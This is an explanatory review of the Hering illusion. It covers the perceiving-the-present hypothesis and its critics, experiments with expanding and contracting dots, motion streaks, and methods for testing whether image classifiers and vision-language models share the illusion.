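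Briscoe's objection about the Ponzo illusion is more relevant to the Hering figure, because both illusions depend on converging lines. William Prinzmetal and colleagues had tested three arrangements of converging lines, each with two upright lines of equal length. Briscoe takes the hypothesis to predict that the right-hand upright will look longer in all three, because it is always nearer the apparent point of convergence. People saw it as longer in one arrangement, shorter in another and equal in the third. A rival theory based on misjudged tilt predicted all three results.

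### Walking, looking and standing still

Several of the seven features mark the heading only if walkers mostly look where they are going. Briscoe doubted that they do. The studies Changizi and colleagues cited for this assumption were of drivers on curved roads, who looked farther around the bend and so away from their current heading. People on foot look around constantly, and they can stay on course by glancing at their goal now and then and lining up their body with it.

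Newer recordings partly support the assumption. Ladouce and Gillebert (2026), in *Gaze and gait dynamics are shaped by terrain type during urban walking*, tracked the eyes of 20 people along a 1.9-kilometre city route. On flat pavement, people mostly looked ahead, though not necessarily exactly where they were heading. They looked at the ground 13% of the time there, compared with 23% on cobblestones and 39% on dirt paths.

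Matthis and colleagues found that in video from head-mounted cameras, the focus of expansion moved rapidly around the image as the walker's head moved with each step, and it rarely matched the direction of travel. When walkers kept their eyes on a fixed point, the flow on the retina streamed outward from that point. The centre of retinal flow is therefore a better guide to where people are looking than to where they are going.

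This is less of a problem for printed spokes, if the visual system treats them as the edges of a path. The edges of a corridor converge on its far end wherever the walker looks. Briscoe nevertheless included vanishing points among the features that depend on gaze.

Briscoe's other general objection applies directly to the Hering figure. A person standing still in a corridor also sees converging lines, and most ordinary scenes contain at least one of the seven features. To avoid constant false forecasts, the visual system would need separate evidence of movement, such as signals from the muscles. But someone looking at a drawing is not moving and has no such signals, so the drawing should not set off a forecast. He asked why, if the features were enough, people don't see illusions everywhere. One possible answer is that they do, but a distortion of a fraction of a degree goes unnoticed in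 everyday scenes and does little harm.

The evidence for compensation is better for moving objects. *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position* reports that early visual responses to a moving object match where the object is at that moment. In the flash-lag effect, a moving object appears ahead of a flash that is level with it, which *Temporal dynamics of motion compression* (Nakayama, Sano and Motoyoshi, 2025) describes as consistent with compensation. But Briscoe cited evidence that activity in MT, a brain area closely tied to perceived motion, lags about 45 milliseconds behind a moving target. He also argued that people can act in time even if their perception lags, because the systems that control movement can correct for the delay themselves.

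Even strong evidence that the brain extrapolates the paths of moving objects would not show that it does the same with a still image. Shinsuke Shimojo, one of Changizi's co-authors, said their new claim was that the brain applies "the same algorithm to perceive a static image". Unlike a moving ball, a printed fan of spokes gives the visual system no speed or direction to extrapolate from, unless the visual system has already mistaken the spokes for motion.

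### Lines that differ only in colour

One class in the 2008 table links high luminance contrast (a large difference in brightness) to an increase in apparent size. Changizi and colleagues supported this link with older reports that geometrical illusions get stronger with more contrast and vanish at equal luminance, when the lines differ from the background in colour but not in brightness. Briscoe replied that the best evidence contradicted those reports.

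That evidence came from Hamburger and colleagues, who tested 20 people on nine illusions, including the Hering. They drew each figure in four versions, one with high luminance contrast, one with low luminance contrast, and two in different pairs of equally bright colours. They measured each illusion by nullification, and every participant experienced every illusion in all four versions.

The Hering illusion was significantly stronger in the high-contrast version than in the other three, although the difference was small compared with the illusion as a whole. Briscoe's summary that all nine illusions were as strong at equal luminance as with luminance contrast therefore slightly overstates the result for the Hering illusion. Its strength also varied between versions in two follow-up experiments. In one, Hamburger and colleagues matched the brightness of the colours separately for each of ten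 people. In the other, they blurred the lines to rule out colour fringes caused by the eye's optics.

The thinness of the spokes may explain the difference. They were only 0.035 degrees wide, a quarter of the width of the other lines, and people see fine detail poorly when it differs from its background only in colour. Hamburger and colleagues thought that lines too thin for colour vision to resolve were also the most likely reason earlier researchers had seen the illusions disappear.

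The finding is stronger evidence against the luminance class than against the idea that spokes suggest forward motion, but it does limit how the visual system could infer that motion from the spokes. The magnocellular pathway, a route from the eye to the cortex that is important for seeing motion, responds very weakly to the colours in this experiment. The illusion was almost as strong with these colours, so it probably does not depend on that pathway.

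Changizi replied the same year in *Response to Briscoe (2010)*, countering the criticisms of the theory and maintaining that Briscoe's points had no bearing on whether the pattern of illusions exists. This last argument is a reasonable defence against the doubts about gaze and standing still, since a pattern can be real even if its explanation is wrong. It works less well against the Ponzo and equal-luminance results, which concern whether the illusions follow the pattern. The hypothesis predicts the pattern, as Briscoe noted, so illusions that break it also weaken the case for the hypothesis.

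## What happens when moving dots replace the spokes?

Printed spokes don't move, so they can only suggest movement. Vaughn and Eagleman replaced them with dots that moved either outward, as when a viewer walks forward, or inward, as when the viewer backs away. If the bowing is a forecast of the next moment, the target lines should bow in opposite directions in these two cases.

### Outward, inward and still

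In the first experiment, thirteen people looked at a red cross in the middle of a screen while two target bars flashed on for 80 milliseconds at a time, with a one-second gap between flashes. The background was either spokes, expanding dots, contracting dots or motionless dots. Participants adjusted the curvature of the bars until the bars looked straight.

A computer scattered 600 dots through a simulated space in front of the observer, then redrew them as if the observer were moving forward or backward at 0.12 metres per second. Dots near the edge of the screen therefore moved faster than dots near the centre, as they do in real optic flow.

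The bars bowed outward over the spokes, the expanding dots and the contracting dots, but not measurably over the motionless dots (p = 0.73). The spokes had the largest effect, and the two directions of motion had nearly identical effects (p = 0.93).

A high p-value doesn't prove that two effects are equal, but the published statistics show roughly how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The average bow was 13.53 times its standard error with expanding dots and 8.19 times with contracting dots. If people's scores in the two conditions were unrelated, the true difference could be as much as 30% of the bow. The results rule out a complete reversal, which would be a difference of 200% of the bow.

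Vaughn and Eagleman plotted the average curvatures on a scale whose highest mark is 0.8 per metre. A bar with a curvature of 0.8 per metre bows by about 0.12 degrees, close to what the formula for a fan of spokes gives when α is 0.02.

### A rule that works only when moving forward

The two pillars from the earlier example show why an accurate forecast should reverse when the viewer moves backward. When a person 5 metres away steps back 10 centimetres, the angle between the pillars shrinks by 0.43 degrees at eye level but by only 0.28 degrees at a height of 3 metres, so the forecast should bow the pillars inward.

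Vaughn and Eagleman acknowledged that their result seems at first to refute the perceiving-the-present hypothesis. They kept a weaker version of it, in which the visual system applies a simple rule that usually works instead of calculating the next moment. Under this rule, the system treats any radial flow as forward motion and bends the scene outward. This would seldom do harm, because people seldom move backward, and when they do, the objects they are approaching are behind them and out of view. When someone did back away, though, the rule would add to the error caused by the delay. In support of their version, they cited a 2004 study by Lewis and McBeath, which found that people usually see motion as forward when it could be either forward or backward.

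There is also evidence that people use radial patterns to judge where they are heading. Niehorster, Cheng and Li (2010), in *Optimal combination of form and motion cues in human heading perception*, showed eight students a cloud of moving dot pairs. The cloud expanded from one point, while every pair was oriented toward another point up to 10 degrees away. The students' judgements of their heading shifted 78% of the way toward the point the pairs indicated. The shift was still 27% when a motionless pattern of pairs lay over a cloud of single moving dots, so stationary marks can influence perceived heading, at least when there is also real motion.

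The size of the bow is harder to reconcile with the rule. At 0.12 metres per second, an observer gets 1.2 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second, which is 2% of the distance to the screen in this experiment. For bars of this size, an accurate forecast would add a bow of only about 0.0005 degrees, as in the earlier calculation. Even a quarter of the 0.12-degree bow calculated above would be more than 50 times too big, so the rule would have to apply a warp suited to something much larger, such as a doorway.

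### Could the dots simply drag the bars?

Vaughn and Eagleman found that contracting dots did not pull the bars inward. This rules out the simpler explanation that moving dots drag nearby lines along with them, which would have fit the results from expanding dots alone.

The direction of motion does affect how some other shapes are distorted. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, three notched discs make people see a triangle with no drawn sides. In *Background motion and the perception of shape defined by illusory contours* (2009), a triangle with sides that curved inward looked regular over expanding dots, and one with sides that bulged outward looked regular over contracting dots. The distortion disappeared when the triangle had real edges. Vaughn and Eagleman's bars also had real edges, which may be why they did not appear to shift with the dots.

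Other illusions reverse when the direction of flow reverses. In *Expanding Universe Illusion*, Phillips, Heard and Tyler (2019) found that the slanted sides of a triangular patch seem to move outward when the texture inside it expands and inward when it contracts. *Robust size illusion produced by expanding and contracting flow fields* reports that a circular region surrounded by moving dots seems to shrink while the dots expand and to grow while they contract. The visual system therefore uses the direction of flow for some judgements of shape and size, but the bowing of the bars seems to depend on a process that does not use it.

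### Motion that comes after the bars

A forecast can use only what has already happened. The second experiment tested whether motion that came after the bars could still affect how they looked.

Eight people saw expanding dots for 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 milliseconds, along with bars that lasted 80 milliseconds. In half the conditions, the dots and bars disappeared together, so any extra motion came before the bars. In the other half, they appeared together, so any extra motion came afterward. A blank screen and a noise pattern filled the six seconds between presentations, to keep the motion in one presentation from affecting the next.

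Longer bursts of motion strengthened the illusion, and it made no difference whether the extra motion came before or after the bars. Vaughn and Eagleman concluded that the visual system combines motion from about 80 milliseconds on either side of the flash.

Only three of the five durations compare motion before the bars with motion after them. The 80-millisecond burst started and ended with the bars in both conditions, so the displays were identical. The 40-millisecond burst fell entirely within the time the bars were visible. The longer bursts are still a problem for an explanation based on strict forecasting, because a forecast could not use motion that had not yet happened.

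The visual system could use later motion if it waited before settling on how the bars looked, but it would then be reconstructing the recent past rather than predicting. Schneider (2018), in *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions*, explained several related illusions without prediction by supposing that vision registers the scene in separate moments of 100 to 150 milliseconds.

### The streaks that moving dots leave

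Vaughn and Eagleman attribute the bowing to motion streaks, the traces that fast-moving objects leave in the visual system. *Interactions between motion and form processing in the human visual system* explains that a nerve cell's response to a flash takes time to build up and fade. A dot moving quickly across the retina therefore leaves a trail of fading activity, like the trail people see behind a firework. The trail lies along the dot's path, so it can excite orientation-selective cells in V1 as a drawn line would.

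A streak has the same orientation whichever way the dot moved, so dots moving in opposite directions should have the same effect if streaks are the cause. *Low-level mediation of directionally specific motion aftereffects* makes this argument about a different illusion. Expanding and contracting dots both leave a fan of streaks around the centre of the screen, which may resemble a faint set of spokes in V1. Motionless dots leave no streaks, and they did not make the bars look bent.

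Motion streaks can also make lines look tilted. In Apthorp and Alais (2009), *Tilt aftereffects and tilt illusions induced by fast translational motion*, four people judged whether a small grating was tilted while blobs drifted around it at 9.5 degrees per second. Half of the blobs moved at random, and the other half shared a direction. When the blobs that shared a direction kept it for eight frames, a grating at a small angle to their path seemed to tilt away from it, just as it does when tilted lines surround it. The illusion disappeared when they kept their direction for only two frames, although their speed was the same. At 1.83 degrees per second, there was no significant illusion even when they kept their direction for eight frames.

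The largest tilts were slightly under 2 degrees, whereas real gratings usually produce tilts of 3 to 4 degrees. Apthorp and Alais attributed the difference to the low contrast of streaks, since a moving dot spreads its light along its path. The low contrast may also be why the spokes bent the bars more than the dots did.

The timing also fits. In *Temporal Integration of Movement*, Alais, Apthorp and colleagues (2011) flashed faint gratings before, during and after half a second of dot motion. Fast dots made a grating parallel to their path harder to see than one at right angles to it. This difference began with gratings flashed 48 milliseconds before the dots started to move, and grew over about 77 milliseconds as the streaks built up. Streaks can therefore interfere with an image shown before them, over nearly the same period as in Vaughn and Eagleman's second experiment. Alais and colleagues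 measured the gratings' visibility, not bending, but their result makes it less likely that the 80-millisecond window has anything to do with forecasting.

### Were the dots fast enough?

It is less certain that Vaughn and Eagleman's own dots left streaks. The vision scientist Wilson Geisler, whom Apthorp and Alais cite, estimated that a dot has to travel about its own width in 100 milliseconds to leave a streak. The dots in the bowing experiments were 0.05 to 0.16 degrees wide, so they needed speeds of 0.5 to 1.6 degrees per second.

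When an observer moves forward at speed v, a point at distance r and at an angle β from the heading crosses the view at this rate, in radians per second:

v sin β / r

The ends of the bars were about 5.7 degrees from the centre of the screen, and the middles were 2 degrees from it. At the slower simulated speed of 0.12 metres per second, a dot 1 metre away would have moved at 0.68 degrees per second beside the end of a bar and at 0.24 degrees per second beside the middle. At that simulated speed, only the smaller dots near the ends would have left streaks.

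Vaughn and Eagleman did not report how far away the imaginary dots were, and at 25 centimetres the speeds would have been four times as high. The middle of each bar also matters less, because radial streaks there cross the bar at right angles and should not tilt it. So the streak explanation is possible, but the published details don't show that most of the dots near the bars met its basic requirement.

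### Why Vaughn and Eagleman chose V1

The simplest explanation would be a single mechanism that responds to stationary lines and to motion in either direction, and combines signals over about 80 milliseconds. Vaughn and Eagleman looked for cells with these properties in three parts of the visual cortex.

Cells in area MT usually respond to motion in one direction, and motion in the opposite direction either has no effect on them or suppresses them. Many cells in MSTd, which receives signals from MT and responds to large patterns of flow, prefer either expansion or contraction. As a population, MSTd cells do not respond to radial lines. Simple cells in V1 respond to lines and to streaks left by motion in either direction, and their timing fits the 80-millisecond window. *Direct evidence for encoding of motion streaks in human visual cortex* cites recordings from macaques in which V1 cells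 responded more strongly to orientations parallel to the motion as its speed increased.

This makes V1 a good candidate, but it does not rule out MT. Niehorster and colleagues cite an older finding that some MT cells respond to stationary bars when the bars are nearly parallel to the cells' preferred direction of motion. MT could also produce bowing that does not depend on direction if some of its cells preferred outward motion, others preferred inward motion, and both groups affected the bars in the same way. Vaughn and Eagleman did not record from any cells, and they left the question to future experiments on primates.

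### Longer flashes and faster dots

The argument for V1 also strengthens a rival to the forecast explanation. If streaks act like lines, angle expansion predicts the same outward bow for expanding and contracting dots, and this prediction doesn't depend on movement through a scene. The formula in the section on angle expansion gives this result because it squares the cosine of the angle.

Vaughn and Eagleman used a third experiment to argue against this alternative. Nine people adjusted bars that lasted between 40 and 640 milliseconds or stayed on continuously. The dots simulated an observer moving forward or backward at either 0.12 or 0.32 metres per second. The illusion was weaker when the bars lasted longer and when the dots moved faster.

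Vaughn and Eagleman suggest that the visual system bends the bars only to the extent that it treats them as part of the moving scene. The longer the bars stay in place or the faster the dots stream past, the clearer it becomes that the bars are separate from the dots, so the illusion should weaken. They argue that angle expansion predicts a stronger illusion in both cases, because longer-lasting bars should make the angles of the crossings clearer and faster dots should look more like lines.

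The argument from duration is weak, because the ordinary tilt illusion also gets stronger when people see it only briefly. Wenderoth and van der Zwan (1989), in *The effects of exposure duration and surrounding frames*, found this with exposures of 10 to 60 milliseconds. Takao, Watanabe and Clifford, in *Angular tuning of tilt illusion depends on stimulus duration*, confirmed it for durations from 10 to 640 milliseconds. They also found that the angle producing the largest effect was wider at short durations, and suggested that inhibition between orientation-selective cells becomes more sharply tuned over time. The bowing experiment was not quite the same, because Vaughn and Eagleman changed how long the bars lasted while the dots kept moving. Still, if the bow is a series of small tilt illusions, it should be weaker when the bars last longer, as they found.

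The effect of speed is also a problem for the streak explanation, though less so than for angle expansion. Faster dots should leave longer streaks. Vaughn and Eagleman suggested that very fast flow becomes indistinguishable from radial lines, to explain why spokes had the largest effect in the first experiment. If so, faster dots should have strengthened the illusion.

They concede that contrast could reconcile both results with angle expansion. A faster dot spreads its light over a longer path, so its streak is fainter and perhaps bends a line less. A briefly flashed bar is also a weak signal, so the background may bend it more easily. If contrast explains the results, none of the three experiments distinguishes the heuristic from angle expansion.

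The evidence for the speed effect is also weaker than it appears. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but its F value of 9.09, with 1 and 208 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. The 208 degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated 216 averages as independent, although they came from only nine people.

Dots circling the centre of the screen might distinguish between the two explanations. Their streaks would form rings. Straight lines over printed rings look bent inward, so angle expansion predicts that the bars will bow inward whether the dots move clockwise or anticlockwise. It is hard to see why a rule for moving forward would bend them inward, since forward motion doesn't make a scene circle.

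Vaughn and Eagleman write that nobody can prove that the warping's purpose is to offset neural delay, and that their results only limit how it could do so.

### Other work on moving versions

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Two other studies, one published the year before and one ten years later, are relevant to parts of the explanation, though neither used bars over expanding and contracting dots.

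Pavan and Bellacosa Marotti (2012), in *Motion Streaks Do Not Influence the Perceived Position of Stationary Flashed Objects*, flashed two soft-edged blobs over dots that moved left in one half of the display and right in the other. Neither slow nor fast dots shifted the blobs' perceived positions for the 11 observers. Vaughn and Eagleman also found no dragging. The blob result doesn't count against the tilt explanation, because a round blob has no orientation for a streak to change.

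The study closest to the bowing experiments reverses their arrangement, moving the target over a fixed background. Matsunaga, Ito and Kanematsu (2023), in *The kinetic Orbison illusion*, moved a dot along a square path over concentric rings. The sides of the path seemed to bend inward, as the sides of a drawn square do, but the effect was 2.36 times as large. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a dot's path replaced the target lines of a Hering figure and appeared distorted in the same way.

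Streaks do not seem to be the main cause of the effect with rings. When people follow a dot with their eyes, its image stays nearly still on the retina and leaves little or no streak. But with eight rings, the path looked about twice as bent to people who followed the dot as to people who kept their eyes on the centre. The paths of slower dots also tended to look more bent, even when people kept their eyes still. The dot did not have to cross any rings for the effect to occur, since two rings that it never crossed made its path look about as bent as eight rings did.

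A moving version of the Zöllner figure gave the opposite result. Matsunaga and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Sieu Khuu in which the illusion shrank or disappeared when the dots were slow, faint or short-lived, all of which weaken streaks. The illusion grew as the dots' speed rose from 0.5 to 16 degrees per second. Streaks therefore seem to matter for some moving versions of these illusions but not others. Nobody has directly tested whether streaks make lines look bowed over expanding and contracting dots.

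## How can an illusion be measured in a network that reports nothing?

People can press keys to adjust the target lines until they look straight, but an image classifier, which only sorts pictures into categories, cannot. Researchers therefore have to build a measure of straightness, and their choice of measure can create an illusion or hide one. Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, tested image classifiers on illusions of size and got different results from two measures of the same networks. Units at the target's location responded more strongly as its real size increased, regardless of its surroundings. But when they decoded the pattern of activity across many units, they found illusion-like errors in the deeper layers. They describe these results as preliminary.

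### Comparing the figure with plain drawings

The simplest method needs no extra training. The researcher shows the network a Hering figure and records the activity of every unit in one layer as a list of numbers, then does the same for pairs of lines without spokes, some straight and some bowed by known amounts. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with a value of 1 when their patterns match exactly. If the list for the Hering figure is most similar to the list for a pair of lines that bow outward, the researcher concludes that the network has the illusion. *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* (Ward, 2019) used a similarity measure to look for illusions in networks trained only to recognise objects.

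This method's weakness is that it compares whole drawings when the question concerns only one part. Suppose a Müller-Lyer figure has a 100-pixel shaft and 20-pixel fins at 45 degrees. Outward fins extend 14 pixels beyond each end, making the drawing 128 pixels wide, while a drawing with inward fins is only 100 pixels wide. A system that registered only overall width would match the first drawing to a longer plain line. People make the same error, but the system's match would not show that it had misjudged the shaft. *MindSet* therefore recommends similarity for comparing complete images and decoders for judging part of an image.

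In a Hering figure, the extra ink has the opposite effect. Where two thin lines of equal width cross at an angle θ, the area they share is proportional to 1/sin θ, so they overlap more when the angle is shallow. The more a line bows inward, the shallower the angles at which it crosses the spokes. A comparison of raw pixels would therefore pull the best match slightly inward. Running the comparison on the pixels first would show how much of the result comes from the drawing alone.

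### Training a decoder

A decoder can concentrate on the target lines. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits the decoder to its activity. The simplest kind multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated bow = w · r + b

Here r is the list of activities, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher adjusts w and b to minimize the decoder's errors on neutral drawings with a known bow, then applies the decoder to the illusion figure. The Hering result in the next section comes from an orientation decoder attached to VGG16, a widely used image classifier.

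A decoder can add its own bias. When the network's activity doesn't fully determine how much a line bows, minimising squared error pulls the estimates toward the average of the training examples. A decoder that accounts for 80% of the variation in bow will, on average, place its estimates only 80% of the way from that average to the true value. Suppose the training lines ranged evenly from 2 pixels inward to 8 pixels outward, with an average of 3 pixels outward. The decoder would then estimate that a straight line bows outward by 0.6 pixels, even without spokes. A researcher who tested only the Hering figure would mistake this bias for an illusion in the same direction as the human one.

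The spokes can also upset the decoder directly. As a simplification, suppose that the activity for a Hering figure is the sum of the activity for the lines and the activity for the spokes. The estimate becomes:

w · r(lines) + w · r(spokes) + b

If the training drawings had no spokes, nothing in the training kept the middle term close to zero. It could be large and have either sign, even if the network represented the lines perfectly.

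### The MindSet protocol

*MindSet* deals with this problem by training decoders on scrambled figures. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, its software detaches the fins from the shaft and scatters them at random over the page, and the decoder learns to estimate the shaft's length. The researcher then tests the decoder on figures with the fins attached. *MindSet* predicts that the decoder will overestimate the shaft with outward fins and underestimate it with inward fins, and that the errors will grow as the fins become more acute.

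The toolbox covers 30 psychological findings, mostly with about 5,000 images per condition. It includes a test for the tilt illusion but no Hering figure. In the tilt test, the decoder learns to estimate the orientation of a central grating on a plain background, and the researcher then adds a surrounding grating. A human-like network should show the greatest repulsion when the two orientations differ by about 20 degrees, and a much weaker attraction at 70 to 80 degrees. An accidental bias is unlikely to produce this pattern, because the error has to change direction as the angle grows.

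The *MindSet* team has so far tested 15 networks on nine of the findings, including three size illusions but not the tilt illusion. The team attached decoders throughout each network, but many of the decoders failed to generalise from the scrambled figures to the intact ones, and some gave negative sizes for circles. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, one of the networks with more reasonable estimates clearly distinguished large surrounding circles from small ones, but its errors were in the opposite direction to people's. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, DeiT3-large showed the human pattern in its middle layers, but most networks did not.

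The team suspects that its decoders were too simple or needed more training, so the failures are weak evidence that the networks lack these illusions. The successes are also weak evidence that the networks have them, because one of a network's many layers may show the expected pattern by chance. The main results come from whichever layer had the largest effect, a common practice that the team itself calls uninformative.

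The size and direction of an error are better guides than its p-value. With thousands of drawings and very little scatter, almost every comparison was highly significant, including those where the error was in the wrong direction.

### Reading the output of a restoration network

Some networks produce an image, so a researcher can measure the illusion in the output. For example, the researcher can give a clean illusion figure to a network trained to remove noise or blur from photographs. If two identical grey patches differ in its output, and the difference matches what people see, the researcher counts this as an illusion. For a Hering figure, the researcher would trace the target lines in the output and measure how much they bow. The same approach works for a network that predicts the next frame of a video.

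This method assumes that the output image corresponds to a percept. Gomez-Villa and colleagues noted this assumption and tried a second method that avoids it. They trained six small networks to remove noise, blur or both. Judged by their outputs, the networks erred in the same direction as people in about 80% of cases across ten illusions of brightness and colour. For the second method, they placed a coloured patch on a coloured surround and searched for the patch that produced the same network response on a neutral background. People's matches shift away from the surround's colour, but the small networks' matches shifted toward it.

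The change of stimulus may matter as much as the change of method. On the colour illusion that most resembled the patches, most of the small networks had already shifted in the opposite direction from people. The researchers attribute this to colour blurring, which lets the surround leak into the patch. Similar leakage between lines would make the target lines of a Hering figure bow inward.

A more basic problem is that a bow in the output might measure poor restoration instead of anything like perception. Training rewards a restoration network for returning what is really there, so an illusion in its output is a mistake that better training should remove. The small networks left errors of about 10% when removing noise, while a 17-layer network left an error of only 2% and showed almost no illusions.

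An effect inside the network may also fail to appear in its output. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied image generators that work by removing noise. They used 35 colour illusions, each with two physically identical regions that look different to people. In the middle layers of their main model, activity differed between the two regions at least twice as much with the misleading context as without it. When they copied this activity into the model while it processed the version without the context, the output pixels did not measurably change. Three other models gave the same result.

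A difference in activity is not a percept. Ranka and Chopra's main measure for detecting the effect ignored its direction, so it shows that the context affected the network, but not that the network erred in the same direction as people.

### Asking a model in words

A vision-language model needs no decoder, but it may recall its answer from text about the figure.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They also made altered versions in which the targets really differed, and control images without the distorting elements. They asked each model whether the targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and gave credit only when both answers were right.

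GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 92% on the original illusions and 4% on the altered ones. On the control images, its score fell from 97% to 52%. It missed many real differences in plain drawings, but far more in drawings that looked like famous illusions. A test with only the original figures would have suggested that the illusions didn't fool GPT-5.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, these instructions raised GPT-5's score on the altered figures by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. They concluded that the model could detect the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But the same pattern would appear if the instructions had only changed the model's usual answer from "same" to "different".

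A model asked how a picture looks can also seem to have an illusion because it recalls the usual answer. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, found that models also gave the usual illusion answer to some control images. Earlier pictures in a conversation can influence later answers too, as the *MindSet* team noticed with GPT-4, so each picture needs a new conversation.

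### A proposed nullification test for the Hering figure

Nullification could avoid several of these problems. The test described here is a proposal, not an experiment that anyone has reported.

The first step is to train a decoder to estimate the bow of two target lines among short segments at random positions and angles. The training bows should range equally far inward and outward, so that their average is zero. The decoder also has to be precise, because the bow that Vaughn and Eagleman measured was at most about 1% of the length of the lines, or about 2 pixels in a small image with lines 180 pixels long. The drawings need smooth edges, because a bow that small would otherwise appear as a few steps.

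Next, the researcher adds the spokes of a Hering figure and varies the true bow of the target lines to find the bow at which the decoder's reading is zero. Repeating the search without spokes corrects for any constant bias. Suppose outward bow is positive and the decoder's reading is 0.8 times the true bow, plus 0.4 pixels without spokes or 2 pixels with them. The reading is then zero at a true bow of −0.5 pixels without spokes and −2.5 pixels with them. The spokes therefore add an apparent outward bow of 2 pixels, which researchers can express as a percentage of line length to compare with human results.

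The researcher then repeats the search with a Wundt figure and with scrambled spokes (the same spokes cut into pieces and placed at random angles). The table gives the corrected apparent bow expected under each of three explanations.

| Drawing | Human-like illusion | Blending of lines and spokes | Decoder upset by any background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hering figure | Outward | Inward | Outward or inward |
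| Wundt figure | Inward | Outward | Same direction as Hering |
| Scrambled spokes | Near zero | Near zero | Same direction as Hering |

Even the human-like pattern could come from the decoder. While learning to ignore the scattered segments, the decoder might learn to subtract the effect of nearby lines and then subtract too much, which would shift the decoded target lines away from the spokes.

The last control should therefore be several untrained copies of the network, each with different random weights and a newly trained decoder. Ranka and Chopra found that activity in untrained networks tracked the strength of the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions almost perfectly, but the direction of the effect varied from copy to copy. A test that ignored direction would have counted all of these effects as illusions. If untrained networks consistently bowed the Hering lines outward as much as trained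 ones did, learning from photographs could not explain the effect.

The researcher should state the expected directions beforehand and report results for every layer, or choose a layer using one set of drawings and test it on another. With a vision-language model, the researcher can ask whether the lines bow outward or inward instead of using a decoder. The null point is the true bow at which the model gives each answer half the time. A model that only repeated what people usually see would answer "outward" at every bow, so it would have no null point.

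## Do image-classifying networks bend the lines of the Hering figure?

In what seems to be the only direct test so far, an image classifier's errors on the Hering figure went in the same direction as people's. In *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019) attached an orientation decoder to VGG16, a network trained to classify about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They argued that people and networks both make this error because they represent common angles more precisely than rare ones.

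### The decoder's errors

The decoder estimated the orientation of the pattern at every pixel in an image. Benjamin and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of drawings of crossed black lines with various curvatures. The training targets were the outputs of a quadrature filter, a formula that measures the orientation of whatever lies within a small window, here about 10 pixels across.

They then gave it the Zöllner and Hering figures, with the target lines horizontal, and plotted its errors along those lines. From left to right on the upper Hering line, the errors were anticlockwise and then clockwise, so the line seemed to climb and then descend. The errors were reversed on the lower line, so the two lines seemed to bow outward, as they do to people. The errors on the Zöllner figure were also in the same direction as people's, and lines with opposite hatching had opposite errors.

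A decoder with only a general clockwise bias would have tilted every line the same way, so the opposite errors within one picture are good evidence of a more specific effect.

Benjamin and colleagues did not add up the tilts to find the size of the bow, or compare the errors with human ones in size. That comparison would be fairly easy. With α at 0.02, which roughly fits the bows that Vaughn and Eagleman plotted, the formula for a fan of spokes gives tilts of slightly under 2 degrees near the ends of the lines.

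### Measuring how precisely a network represents an angle

People notice a one-degree tilt more easily in a vertical line than in a diagonal one. Vertical and horizontal edges are also the most common in ordinary scenes. This connection would follow from efficient coding, the principle that a system with limited resources represents common values more precisely than rare ones.

To look for the same pattern in networks, Benjamin and colleagues used Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a set of responses distinguishes one value from the next. If f(θ) is the list of activities in a layer when the image has orientation θ, then:

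J(θ) = ‖∂f/∂θ‖²

To calculate J, you change the orientation slightly, work out how much each unit's activity changes per degree, and add the squares of those numbers. For two units whose activity changes by 3 and 4 per degree, J is 9 + 16 = 25. This version assumes that every unit has the same amount of random noise. The smallest change in orientation that a decoder could reliably detect is then proportional to 1/√J.

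A code that carries as much information as possible about θ has J proportional to p², where p(θ) is how often each value occurs. If vertical lines are three times as common as diagonal ones, J should be nine times as large for vertical lines, and the smallest detectable tilt should be a third as large as for diagonal lines.

Benjamin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. J peaked at horizontal and vertical orientations, though for coarse gratings the peaks appeared only in later layers. They also trained a decoder to estimate the orientation of noisy striped textures. Its estimates varied least where J was highest, and they shifted away from the nearest horizontal or vertical as the noise increased.

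### Why errors would point away from common values

Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, proposed a model in which efficient coding often produces that kind of shift, away from common angles. The shift may seem backwards because someone who is unsure of an angle might be expected to guess a common one.

The visual system can be modeled as placing every angle on an internal scale that spreads common angles out and squeezes rare ones together, with noise of the same size everywhere. If the reading is 20 degrees and wider angles are rarer, the true angle could be somewhat smaller or larger, but the larger possibilities lie closer together on the scale, so the noise spans more degrees on that side. The average of the possible angles is therefore more than 20 degrees.

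To put this in symbols, let u be the position on the scale and let θ = G(u) be the angle placed there. Efficient coding makes the slope of G equal to 1/p. If the noise has a small standard deviation σ, an observer who reports the average candidate is wrong by about σ²G″(u). Half of this comes from averaging the candidates for each reading, and the other half comes from the scatter of the readings themselves. Since G″ equals half the slope of 1/p², the result is:

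bias ≈ (σ²/2) × d/dθ [1/p(θ)²]

In the scene statistics described earlier, narrow angles between crossing lines are more common than wide ones, so p falls as the angle widens and 1/p² rises. For example, if angles near 10, 20 and 30 degrees occurred in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, 1/p² would be proportional to 0.06, 0.11 and 0.25. Because the slope of 1/p² is positive, the bias is positive and acute angles look wider than they are. The bias is zero at a right angle, because every crossing with an angle of θ on one side has 180° − θ on the other, so p is symmetrical about 90 degrees and has no slope there. This matches the Hering figure, where the line does not seem to tilt at its middle.

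The formula depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* describes a framework where noise inside the nervous system pushes estimates away from common orientations, while noise in the picture pulls them toward common ones. The AlexNet result doesn't fit this framework neatly, because noise in the pictures strengthened the push away. This is possibly because the decoder learned from the textures rather than from photographs, so it may never have learned to expect horizontal and vertical orientations.

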